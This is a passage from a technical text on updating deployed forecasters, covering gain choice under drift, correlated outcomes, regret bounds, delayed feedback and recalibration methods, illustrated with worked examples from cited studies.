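In the random walk, the world changes in small steps, but real changes are sometimes sudden. If the bias in the fifty-outcome example jumps by ten points overnight, a gain of 0.07 takes nine days to remove half of the jump and three weeks to bring what remains below two points. A gain of 0.3 would get it below two points in five days, but when changes are small, it would leave an error of 2.8 points instead of 1.8.

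In *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks*, Yimeng Qiu (2026) studies investors who assume that the returns they are estimating change only smoothly. This assumption makes their gain too small, and Qiu proves that their estimates stay biased for several periods after a break. The less change they expect, the longer the bias lasts.

One remedy is to let the gain depend on recent errors. Shephard describes a rule, proposed by Trigg and Leach in 1967, that sets the gain to the absolute value of the smoothed error divided by the smoothed absolute error. The gain is 1, a full correction, when recent errors all have the same sign, and near 0 when positive and negative errors cancel. But short runs of same-signed errors also occur by chance. With the usual smoothing weight of 0.2, independent, unbiased errors produce an average gain of about a third, several times the best gain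 in the example. Heavier smoothing reduces these false alarms but delays the response to a real break.

Other changes are real but don't last. Suppose an unusual weather pattern makes the forecasts five points too high for ten days. By the tenth day, a gain of 0.07 has built up a correction of 2.7 points. Once the pattern ends, that correction is itself an error, and it takes nine days to halve. A gain of 0.3 would build up a correction of 4.9 points.

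Glahn found a case like this in Appleton, Minnesota. Forecasts there were clearly too low for the first few days of October 2011. With a gain of 0.1, the correction climbed to 2.5°F, but it peaked after the run of low forecasts had ended.

Deriving the gain from a random walk assumes that every change is permanent, because a random walk has no tendency to return to where it started. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, offer a rule for cases where this assumption is wrong. Each update moves the estimate partly towards the latest observation and partly towards a long-run average. For a deployed forecaster, the frozen model could take the place of the long-run average, so that a correction fades unless new outcomes keep supporting it.

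If the world isn't changing, even a modest gain of 0.07 adds a typical error of 1.3 points to a perfectly calibrated system for as long as the updates continue. The next section covers regret bounds, which don't require assuming any particular kind of world.

### When nobody knows how fast the world changes

Developers need W and V to calculate the best gain. If the outcomes are independent, developers can calculate V from the number of outcomes and the forecast probabilities. W is much harder to estimate. In the example, the difference between one day's average error and the next has a variance of 84.25, and world change contributes only 0.25 of that.

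Comparing monthly averages works better, because averaging reduces the noise and the bias has time to move over a month. World change then accounts for about 5.0 of the total variance of 7.8. But a year of data gives only eleven comparisons, so the estimate of W is still crude. Yimeng Qiu makes the same point about investors, who learn the current level of returns much faster than they learn how often and how far returns shift.

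The formula still works well when developers moderately misjudge how fast the bias wanders. If it wanders by 0.5 points a day but they believe the figure is 1 or 0.25, the resulting gain raises the typical error only from 1.8 points to 2.0. A tenfold mistake in either direction raises the error to about 4 points.

Mistakes of that size are possible when the world alternates between calm and turbulent periods. Shephard estimated q for US inflation from 1947 to 2012 and found that it changed roughly a hundredfold, which means the size of the steps relative to the noise changed tenfold. The best forecast of inflation was close to the latest figure in the early 1980s, but by 2012 it was an average over many quarters.

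A gain suited to one of these periods would have been badly wrong in the other. Shephard fixed the models' settings using data up to 2004 and ran the models through the Great Recession. The version with a constant q overreacted to a sharp fall in inflation and made very large errors afterwards. Shephard's alternative reacted more appropriately to the same shock. It runs a thousand or more copies of the updating rule side by side, each with its own changing q, and replaces those that forecast badly with copies of those that forecast well. Running a thousand copies takes little computation when each one tracks a single number, but it would take far more with a large language model.

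### One election, many questions

Developers can also get V wrong by treating related outcomes as independent. A single presidential election can settle questions about the winner, the cabinet, tariffs and court appointments, so fifty such outcomes carry less information than fifty independent ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecaster can therefore top a benchmark by guessing the winner and making every other forecast fit that guess.

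Suppose a hundred questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. A calibrated forecaster answers 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster guesses the winner and answers every question with 90% confidence, scoring 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The second forecaster's expected score is worse, at 0.41, but half the time the actual score beats the calibrated forecaster's. When that happens, an update trained on the outcomes would reward the same lucky guess a hundred times.

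Statisticians allow for such correlation with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outcomes in each related group and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of outcomes by the design effect gives the number of independent outcomes that would be equally informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through an example with groups of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 100 outcomes are only as informative as about 29 independent ones. Detecting a five-point error then takes about 2,240 cases instead of 660.

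If the fifty daily outcomes in the example fall into two such groups, they carry about as much information as fifteen independent outcomes. The noise is then 12 points instead of 6.5, and the best gain falls to 0.04. A team that kept the gain at 0.07 would have a typical error of 2.6 points while believing it was 1.8. The effect is larger on a day when one election settles all fifty questions the same way. The noise is then 46 points, as for a single outcome, and the same gain moves the forecasts by about 3.4 points instead of the usual half a point.

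Adding more questions about the same election reduces the noise only up to a limit. Grimmer and colleagues show that the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy, over T elections with N state results in each, is σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T, where σ² is the variance for a single result and ρ is the correlation between results in the same election. Adding states shrinks only the first term. If ρ is 0.2, one election gives no more information about accuracy than five independent results would, however many states or counties are included.

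Grimmer and colleagues also, in effect, tested a frozen model. They simulated elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecasts gave exactly the right probabilities, and compared those forecasts with its 2016 ones. It took 14 elections, or 56 years, for the 2020 forecasts to earn reliably better Brier scores on state results.

Correlation matters much more for some types of question than for others. Guang Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured its effect on two tests of language models. One uses school mathematics problems that researchers generate by changing the details in a set of templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 different templates, but 9.2 points on ten problems from each of ten templates. Error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time when they were calculated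 as if the problems were independent. The other test uses programming tasks from 12 software projects, where the correlation was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Developers therefore need to measure the correlation between outcomes, which they can't do if all the outcomes come from one source. A common method, which *evalci* includes, is to resample whole groups of related outcomes and see how much the average changes. When Guang Qiu tried this with tasks from only two projects, the 95% error bars contained the true score 53% of the time, and they never did with tasks from one project. Estimating the correlation from other systems' earlier results worked much better. Ten systems were enough to predict the spread of a typical new system's scores to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two projects. A team updating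 a political forecaster would likewise have to estimate the correlation from earlier elections, before the next election settles hundreds of the forecaster's questions in one night.

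## Regret bounds and what they guarantee

The best gain in the last section came from using a model of how the world changes, and a team can get that model wrong. Online learning theory requires no such model. It treats forecasting as a repeated game, and its guarantees hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one an opponent chooses to do the most damage.

The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces its subject with a number-guessing game. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number y between 0 and 1, the learner guesses a number x, and the opponent reveals y. The learner's loss is (x − y)². If y can only be 0 or 1, the game is the same as forecasting the probability of rain each day, with the Brier score as the loss.

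Nobody can promise a low total score in this game, because the outcomes may be impossible to predict. The theory instead promises a score close to that of some alternative, called the comparator. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the comparator's total loss on the same outcomes. In static regret, the comparator is the best single choice in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − min over u of Σ ℓₜ(u)

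Here ℓₜ(x) is the loss that choice x brings in round t, and the sums run over all T rounds. For Brier scores, the best single forecast is the share of days on which it rained. If it rains on 70 days out of 100, someone who always answers 70% has a total score of 21. A learner with a total of 24 has a regret of 3, or 0.03 per day. (The statistician Leonard Savage, to whom Orabona traces the idea, disliked the word "regret" because it seemed "charged with emotion".)

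A simple strategy for this game is to guess the average of all past outcomes. Orabona proves that its regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the opponent does. After 1,000 rounds the bound is about 32, or 0.032 per forecast, and the bound per forecast keeps shrinking towards zero. If the frozen model is among the fixed choices, the bound also limits how much worse an updating system can do than the frozen model.

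### Online gradient descent

Guessing the past average is a case of "follow the leader", which means always making the choice that would have been best so far. This strategy fails badly in other games, such as one of Orabona's examples, where the learner picks x between −1 and 1 and its loss is z × x. The value of z is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. The best choice so far switches between 1 and −1 after every round, so the learner's loss is 1 in every round from the second on. Always picking 0 would have led to no loss.

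Online gradient descent limits how far the learner moves. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced it for problems like these. After each round, the learner:

1. computes the gradient gₜ of the loss at its current choice, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest;
2. moves in the opposite direction, to xₜ − ηgₜ, where η is the step size;
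3. returns to the nearest allowed choice if the step has gone outside the allowed range.

The gradient of the Brier score is 2(p − y), so each update with step size η closes a fraction 2η of the gap between the forecast p and the outcome y. This is the gain rule from the earlier sections, with a gain of 2η. The Dallas system has a gain of 0.1, so it uses online gradient descent with a step size of 0.05.

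The proof of the regret bound is short. Let D be the greatest distance between two allowed choices, G the largest possible gradient, and u any fixed comparator.

- A step changes the squared distance to u, so that ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2ηgₜ·(xₜ − u) + η²G². Returning to the allowed range never takes the learner further from u.
- If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, then gₜ·(xₜ − u) is at least ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u), the amount by which u beat the learner in that round.
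- Combining the two gives ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ (‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.
- When we add up all T rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and last, which leaves Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The first term comes from starting in the wrong place and moving slowly. The second comes from reacting to every outcome, including the uninformative ones. The sum is smallest when η = D/(G√T), which makes the bound DG√T. Orabona shows that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor for convex losses in general. Setting η this way requires knowing T in advance. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimisation for machine learning, removes that requirement with a step size that shrinks over time as D/(G√t), and the regret is then at most 3DG√T.

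In the rain game D is 1 and G is 2. Over 1,000 days the best step size corresponds to a gain of about 0.03, and the bound is 63, or 0.063 per forecast. This bound is weak, because when the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster beats one who always answers 50% by only 0.04 per forecast. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per forecast takes 40,000 outcomes. At FutureWorld's rate of 320 usable outcomes a day, collecting them would take 125 days, even if every outcome helped to correct the same number.

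The past average has a better bound because squared error is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Gradient descent can achieve the same bound with a step size of 1/(2t), which makes its gain on day t equal to 1/t and its forecast exactly the past average. By day 1,000 the gain is 0.001, which works very well if the chance of rain has stayed the same throughout, but makes the forecast adjust very slowly if that chance has just changed.

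### When the comparator moves

A learner can have low static regret and still make poor forecasts. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives essentially this example: an event never happens in the first half of a T-day period and always happens in the second. The best fixed forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25 every day, so a learner that answered 50% throughout would have no static regret. A forecaster who switched from 0% to 100% at the right moment would score zero, which is T/4 lower in total.

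Dynamic regret replaces the single comparator u with a sequence u₁, …, u_T that can change from round to round. It measures how much a team lost by not following the changes in the world perfectly, whereas static regret measures how much it lost by not knowing the best unchanging version from the start. The sequence needs some restriction, because otherwise it could match each day's outcome and have zero loss. In the rain game, a sensible choice for uₜ is the true chance of rain on day t.

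Gradient descent needs only larger steps to compete with a moving comparator. Let P be the path length, the total distance the comparator travels. Orabona shows that the regret is at most (D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The best step size is √(1 + 2P/D) times the one for a fixed comparator, and the bound grows by the same factor. If the true chance of rain moves by a total of 400 percentage points over 1,000 days, P is 4, so the step size and the bound both triple. The gain rises to about 0.095 and the bound to 190.

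A chance that wanders by 0.5 points a day, as in the last section, travels about that far in 1,000 days. With one outcome a day, the best gain in that example was only 0.01. A gain of 0.095 would roughly double the typical error, because it is set to protect against every possible sequence. A team with good evidence that the world changes in small random steps should use the smaller gain.

### Variation budgets and restarts

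Besbes and colleagues study a learner that sees only a noisy version of each gradient. They limit how much the world can change with a variation budget V_T (unrelated to the noise variance V of the last section). It caps the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in expected loss from one round to the next:

Σ max over x of |fₜ(x) − fₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ V_T

where fₜ is the expected loss in round t. For Brier scores, the largest change in expected loss between two days equals the change in the true probability. A budget of 1 therefore allows the chance of rain to move by 100 points in total, either in one jump from 0% to 100% or in a hundred shifts of one point.

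The method divides time into blocks of Δ rounds and restarts the learner at the beginning of each one. The regret has two sources. First, the learner has to find the best fixed choice again in each block, which adds regret of order √Δ per block, or about T/√Δ over all T/Δ blocks. Second, the environment changes during a block while the fixed choice used for comparison does not, which adds at most 2ΔV_T in total. Longer blocks reduce the first term but increase the second. Setting Δ = (T/V_T)^(2/3) balances them, giving regret of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3).

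For 1,000 rounds and a budget of 1, the blocks should be 100 rounds long, and the regret is of order 100. With a budget of 8, they should be 25 rounds long, and the regret is of order 200. So eight times as much change only doubles the regret, as long as the team knows about it. The table adds T/√Δ and ΔV_T, leaving out constants:

| Block length | Cost of relearning | Total if V_T = 1 | Total if V_T = 8 |
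|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 447 | 452 | 487 |
| 25 | 200 | 225 | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 900 |
| 400 | 50 | 450 | 3,250 |

A team that prepares for a budget of 8 but faces a budget of 1 loses little, with a total of 225 instead of 200. If it prepares for 1 but faces 8, its total is 900 instead of 400.

A restart doesn't have to discard everything learned so far, since a new block can begin from the last choice of the old one. Besbes and colleagues also show that a constant, well-chosen step size achieves the same rate without restarts. In the rain game, their formula gives a gain of 0.05 for a budget of 1 and 0.1 for a budget of 8.

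Including constants roughly doubles the totals in the table. The best bound for 1,000 rounds and a budget of 1 becomes about 400, although a forecaster who answers 50% every day is guaranteed a regret of no more than 250. The rate describes how regret grows over long periods, and actual regret can be far lower. In Besbes and colleagues' simulations with noisy gradients, regret grew in proportion to √T, with a multiplier between 0.05 and 0.94, which would give a regret between 2 and 30 at 1,000 rounds.

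No method can beat the V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate on every convex problem with this kind of feedback. Besbes and colleagues prove this with an example in which a coin toss at the start of each block selects one of two almost flat loss functions. The functions are too similar to distinguish through the noise, but their best choices are far apart. Brier scores avoid this problem because a small change in expected loss moves the best forecast only slightly. For strongly convex losses like these, the achievable rate improves to √(V_T T), or about 32 for a budget of 1 and 89 for a budget of 8.

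If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, whatever the method. The random walk is an example, because it moves by about the same amount every month. This is why even the best gain in the last section left a permanent error. Updating can bring average regret down to zero only if change becomes rarer or smaller relative to the number of outcomes.

### Not knowing how much will change

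Both the block length and the step size depend on how much the world will change, which developers can't know in advance. Besbes and colleagues left this problem open. Later work largely solves it by running several learners side by side and giving more weight to those that have done well.

ADER, one such method that Orabona describes, runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before. It outputs a weighted average of their choices and shifts weight towards the copies with lower losses. Over 1,000 rounds it needs only eight copies, which all learn from the same gradient. One of them will always have a step size within a factor of two of the best. Finding that copy adds regret that grows only slightly faster than √T. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) improves the guarantees for curved losses such as squared error and log loss.

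*Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Aggarwal, 2026) varies the block length instead of the step size. The method runs one learner that restarts every round, another that restarts every two rounds, another every four, and so on, for a total of eleven over 1,000 rounds. It doesn't require the path length, the size of the gradients or the amount of noise as inputs, and its regret is within a constant factor of the lowest any method can achieve. This holds even when the noise has infinite variance, so that rare, enormous errors dominate. Yes-or-no outcomes can't produce such errors, but Aggarwal cites measurements of heavy-tailed gradient noise in neural network training.

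These methods suit forecasters better than agents. Once a forecaster knows that it rained, it can work out what any other forecast would have scored. An agent that refunded a customer doesn't learn what would have happened if it had refused. Researchers call this bandit feedback. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) studies a learner that sees only a noisy score for the choice it made and adapts to an unknown variation budget. The paper limits how the losses can change. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) reports that when an opponent can choose the losses freely, earlier methods achieved the best dependence on the comparator's movement only if they knew that movement, or an upper limit on it, beforehand.

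Eight or eleven copies of a correction layer cost almost nothing to run, unlike eight or eleven copies of a large language model.

### The cost of waiting for outcomes

So far the learner has seen each outcome before making its next choice. If every outcome arrives d rounds late, the regret grows as √((1 + d)T) instead of √T, so a delay of three rounds doubles it and a delay of 99 rounds multiplies it by ten. To reach the same regret per forecast as it would without the delay, the learner needs 1 + d times as many outcomes.

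The oldest method for handling delay, which Orabona credits to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), also shows where the formula comes from. With a delay of three rounds, the method runs four separate learners in rotation. Each learner's last outcome arrives before its next turn, so the delay doesn't affect it, but it learns from only a quarter of the outcomes. Each learner's regret is of order √(T/4), so the total for all four is of order √(4T).

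A single learner can achieve the same rate if its steps are smaller by a factor of about √(1 + d). With ordinary steps it would overshoot. Suppose a forecast is ten points too high and the outcome takes a month to arrive. The system repeats the error daily for that month, and each of those forecasts later triggers its own correction, even though the first few may have fixed the problem. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) separates the regret into a learning term that doesn't depend on the delay and a drift term that the delay causes.

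When delays vary, the regret is of order √(T + total delay), where total delay is the sum of the delays of all outcomes. For curved losses, older bounds multiplied log T by the longest delay, so a single late outcome could make the guarantee useless. For strongly convex losses, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Hao Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) replaced the longest delay with the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once. If a forecaster answers one question a day for 1,000 days, and every outcome arrives immediately except one that takes 500 days, this changes the multiplier from 500 to 1. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Hao Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to a wider class of curved losses, with a single algorithm that adapts to the type of loss without needing it specified.

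Curvature helps much less when delays are long. If every outcome takes 30 days, the new bound for strongly convex losses over 1,000 days is about 180, ignoring constants, and the one for general convex losses is about 176. With a seven-day delay, the figures are about 55 and 89. All of these bounds compare the learner with a fixed choice, so they leave out the additional loss from outdated outcomes when the world changes.

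### Limits of the guarantees

A regret bound limits the total regret over a period but does not show how that regret is spread across days. A regret of 63 over 1,000 days could mean that the system's loss was 0.063 higher than the comparator's every day, or that the two were equal on 930 days and the system's was 0.9 higher on each of the other 70. Those 70 days could all follow a sudden change, when users most need good forecasts.

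Stronger guarantees limit the regret on every interval within the period, but they are too loose to be informative about short intervals. For one method that Orabona analyses, the bound for a 30-day stretch starting on day 1,000 of the rain game is more than 68, even though the Brier scores for 30 days can't add up to more than 30. Good interval guarantees also don't ensure the best dynamic regret over the whole period. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (2026) constructs cases in which an algorithm has the best possible interval regret but not the best possible dynamic regret.

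The more serious problem for AI developers is that the second step of the proof requires convexity, and the loss of a large neural network is not a convex function of its weights. Averaging two good sets of weights can produce a bad network. Without convexity, a step that reduces the latest loss may move the weights away from the best ones, and the DG√T bound no longer follows. Good results on test data can't replace a proof, because test data don't include the worst sequences. Orabona mentions that Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, turned out to fail on particular sequences of losses.

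The bounds do apply to some correction layers. Log loss is convex in the slope and intercept of Platt scaling, so a team that updates only those two numbers, within fixed limits, can have a regret guarantee. A team that updates the model's weights can still use what the theory recommends about step sizes and delays, but the guarantee doesn't apply to those updates.

Regret also depends on the loss the developers chose. If they train on thumbs-up ratings, low regret means the system gets almost as many thumbs-up as the comparator would have, which may not be what the developers want. If someone falsifies the outcomes, the guarantee applies to the falsified outcomes. Regret is computed by scoring the comparator on the outcomes that occurred, even where different forecasts would have led to different outcomes.

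Finally, low regret is of little use if every comparator is poor. The forecaster who answers 30% every morning, in the city where it rains on 30% of days, has no static regret but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A team could choose stronger comparators by allowing a different forecast for each of 50 weather patterns, and keep a separate past average for each. But over 1,000 days, the bound of 4 + 4 ln T would then grow from 32 to about 800, because each average would be based on only about 20 outcomes. It would take 50,000 outcomes to bring the bound back to 0.032 per forecast.

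## Recalibration as the smallest useful update

Regret bounds get looser as a learner adjusts more quantities, which is a reason to adjust as few as possible. Recalibration adjusts one or two quantities in a correction layer and leaves the model itself unchanged.

The standard method is Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a slope and adds an intercept. Clinical researchers call the same method logistic recalibration, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* credits it to Cox, who proposed it in 1958.

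### An intercept and a slope

Suppose a system's 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. The log-odds of 80% are ln 4, or 1.39, and those of 70% are 0.85, so the forecasts need a shift of about −0.54. An intercept of −0.54 makes this correction, and so does a slope of 0.61, because 0.61 × 1.39 is also 0.85. The two have very different effects on other forecasts:

| Original forecast | With an intercept of −0.54 | With a slope of 0.61 |
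|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 86% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 37% | 50% |
| 20% | 13% | 30% |
| 5% | 3% | 14% |

Choosing between an intercept correction and a slope correction requires outcomes for events forecast at 20% as well as those forecast at 80%. If the 20% events happen 13% of the time, the system overestimates all probabilities and its intercept needs correcting. If they happen 30% of the time, the system is overconfident in both directions and its slope needs correcting. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, add that a slope above 1 corrects underconfidence, and that even a negative slope can make sense if the world has changed so much that events with higher forecasts are now less likely to happen.

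If the slope is positive, recalibration doesn't change which of two patients the model ranks as riskier. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* therefore concludes that recalibration can't change a model's discrimination, its ability to tell cases apart. The AUC, which measures that ability, stays the same.

An intercept can make answers to related questions inconsistent. If a system gives rain 80% and no rain 20%, applying the −0.54 shift to both answers produces 70% and 13%, which add up to 83%. A slope with no intercept avoids this problem, as long as the original answers add up to 100%.

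### Fifty outcomes and a prior

The −0.54 shift is correct only if the 70% figure is exact. The standard error of the shift is 1/√(n × q(1 − q)), where n is the number of forecasts and q is the share that came true. If 35 of 50 forecasts came true, the standard error is 1/√10.5, or 0.31. The 95% range for the shift is then −1.14 to 0.07, which puts the corrected forecast between 56% and 81%, so the original 80% could still be right.

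A prior allows for this uncertainty. Suppose experience with similar systems suggests that the required shift is usually within about 0.3 of zero, which the developers express as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. They then weight the prior and the outcomes by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The precision is 11.1 for the prior and 10.5 for the outcomes, so each gets about half the weight. The shift shrinks to about −0.25, and the 80% forecast becomes 76% instead of 70%. With 500 outcomes and the same 70% frequency, the outcomes get about 90% of the weight, the shift is −0.49 and the forecast becomes 71%. The weight on the outcomes acts as the gain for the whole batch.

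*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses a simple version of this rule. It fits one slope and intercept to all past questions and another pair to each group of questions, using only outcomes available at the time of the forecast. For a group with n outcomes, the group's own fit gets a weight of n/(n + 50) and the overall fit gets the rest, so the weights are equal at 50 outcomes.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses one slope and intercept for all nine sources of questions, plus a separate offset for each source. A penalty pulls the offsets towards zero. The offsets help because a system can be overconfident on one source and underconfident on another, as this one was on Polymarket and the economic database DBnomics. If both sources shared a single slope and intercept with no offsets, the opposing corrections they need would partly cancel, leaving both miscalibrated.

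### Calibration against an adversary

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who can't randomise loses, because Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is 50% or lower and keep the day dry otherwise. Every low forecast is then too low and every high one too high.

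The forecaster can win by drawing each forecast at random from two nearby values, such as 45% and 55%. Nature may know the odds of each draw but not its result. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes this opponent as seeing everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. With well-chosen odds, the forecaster's calibration record can hardly get worse on average, whether it rains or not.

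This guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, but the forecasts may be useless. When Gupta and Ramdas ran one such method on historical rain data, it ended up predicting the long-run average, like the forecaster who says 30% every morning.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain the problem by splitting the Brier score into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it came true. The refinement score is the average variance of outcomes among days with the same forecast, which is low when the forecaster has sorted wet days from dry ones. The two add up to the Brier score. If wet and dry days alternate, three forecasters might score as follows (lower is better):

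| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who answers 75% and 25% is badly calibrated but sorts the days perfectly, so relabelling the forecasts as 100% and 0% would make them perfect. Relabelling can't help the forecaster who always answers 50%, because every day would still get the same forecast.

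### Calibeating and online Platt scaling

Foster and Hart's method, calibeating, relabels forecasts as outcomes arrive. It replaces each forecast with the share of times the event has happened after that same forecast. If it has rained on 70% of the days when the model forecast 80%, the next 80% forecast becomes 70%. In the long run, whatever the outcomes, the new forecasts beat the old Brier score by at least the old calibration score, hence the name.

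Recalibration adds some error while it learns how often each forecast comes true. With k distinct forecasts, the new Brier score after t outcomes exceeds the old refinement score by at most k(ln t + 1)/t. For ten distinct forecasts, this bound is 0.079 after 1,000 outcomes and 0.010 after 10,000. Correcting a ten-point error improves the Brier score by only 0.01, so the bound guarantees a benefit only after about 10,000 outcomes. The excess is usually smaller than the bound. If each of the ten forecasts came true a steady 70% of the time, the excess would be about 0.002 after 10,000 outcomes.

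Platt scaling needs fewer outcomes because it estimates only two numbers, a slope and an intercept, from all of them together. In online Platt scaling, Gupta and Ramdas update both numbers after every outcome. They prove that its regret against the best fixed slope and intercept grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Because even the best slope and intercept can leave some miscalibration, they also offer a version that groups the corrected forecasts into ten bins and applies calibeating to the bins.

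They tested both methods on four public datasets, reordered to imitate a changing world. One task was to predict which bank customers would take up a savings offer. The model trained on the first 1,000 customers, and later customers were progressively older or younger. Online Platt scaling had lower calibration error than either the frozen model or a correction fitted once, and adding calibeating reduced the error further. The forecasts lost almost none of their ability to separate cases.

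Refitting the slope and intercept only at intervals (every 500 outcomes on the bank data) did almost as well as updating them continuously on all four datasets, but much worse in simulations that Gupta and Ramdas built with stronger drift. The benefit of updating a correction after every outcome therefore depends on how fast the world is changing.

### Two kinds of regret

A hospital that updates a risk model needs to know how much worse than the frozen model it could become. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, answer this by measuring regret against two comparators:

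- Type I regret is the updated model's average log loss minus the frozen model's, or zero if the updated model did better.
- Type II regret is the updated model's average log loss minus that of the best sequence of revisions in hindsight, again with a minimum of zero.

Suppose the frozen model averages a loss of 0.60 over a year and the best sequence of revisions would have averaged 0.55. An updated model that averages 0.57 has no Type I regret and a Type II regret of 0.02. If it averages 0.62 instead, its Type I regret is 0.02 and its Type II regret is 0.07.

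The terms "Type I regret" and "Type II regret" come from statistical testing, with "keep the original model" as the null hypothesis. Updating when nothing needed to change is like a Type I error, and failing to update when something did is like a Type II error. Updating more often or by larger amounts tends to raise Type I regret and lower Type II regret. A team can guarantee zero Type I regret by never updating, but then it has no protection if the world changes.

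Feng and colleagues propose two ways to update the correction. Bayesian logistic revision (BLR) starts from a prior centred on the original correction and updates that prior with each outcome, assuming that the right correction never changes. A variant called MarBLR assumes that the right correction may shift by a random amount at any step, with a probability the developers choose. MarBLR adapts faster but has a weaker Type I guarantee, because part of its bound doesn't shrink as outcomes accumulate.

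For BLR, the Type I bound is of order (d/T) × ln(1 + T/d), where T is the number of outcomes and d the number of quantities the update adjusts. It holds for any sequence of outcomes. Leaving out constants, it gives:

| Quantities adjusted (d) | Bound after 500 outcomes | Bound after 100,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.0002 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 0.95 |
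| 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Always answering 50% gives a log loss of 0.69, so a bound of 1.00 on the additional loss gives no protection. Keeping the bound near 0.02 takes about 280 outcomes for each quantity adjusted. For the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, that would be over two trillion outcomes, or 15 years of Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day. The proof applies to logistic corrections, so it wouldn't cover those weights anyway.

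A narrower prior tightens the guarantee by keeping the corrected model closer to the frozen one. Feng and colleagues chose priors that limited Type I regret to 5% of the frozen model's initial loss, or 10% when they adjusted more quantities.

### Simulated patients and hospital admissions

Feng and colleagues first simulated 500 patients arriving one at a time while the relation between the patients' characteristics and their disease changed. They measured calibration with an index on which 0 is perfect. The frozen model averaged 0.910. Recalibration that accounted for two patient subgroups lowered this to 0.265 with BLR and 0.241 with MarBLR.

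When MarBLR did not account for subgroups, the index was 0.176 for the larger subgroup (80% of patients) and 0.590 for the smaller one. Accounting for subgroups improved the smaller group's figure to 0.498 but worsened the larger group's to 0.233. All four figures are better than the frozen model's 0.612 and 1.371. But the regret guarantee covers only the average over all patients, so a hospital that wants a guarantee for each subgroup has to run a separate correction for each.

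Calibration error also spiked early, when the corrections were based on few outcomes, and in one simulation the updated models were briefly worse than the frozen one. In another test, the correction combined the original model with one that the researchers kept refitting, and they deliberately made the refitted model deteriorate after 100 patients. Every updating method then got worse, but later recovered as it gave the refitted model less weight. Because the guarantee applies to average loss, it allows such temporary declines.

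The real-world study used 108,002 admissions to the University of California, San Francisco's hospitals between 2012 and 2020, of which 2,756 led to a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition. The original model trained on the first 2,500 admissions. Diagnosis rates then fell, and its predictions became too high. (AUC here runs from 0 to 1.)

| Method | Calibration index | AUC | Log loss |
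|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.526 | 0.904 | 0.099 |
| Recalibration with BLR | 0.693 | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| Recalibration with MarBLR | 0.450 | 0.907 | 0.079 |
| Continual refitting alone | 0.657 | 0.924 | 0.078 |
| Original and refitted models combined with BLR | 0.429 | 0.924 | 0.071 |
| Original and refitted models combined with MarBLR | 0.482 | 0.925 | 0.072 |

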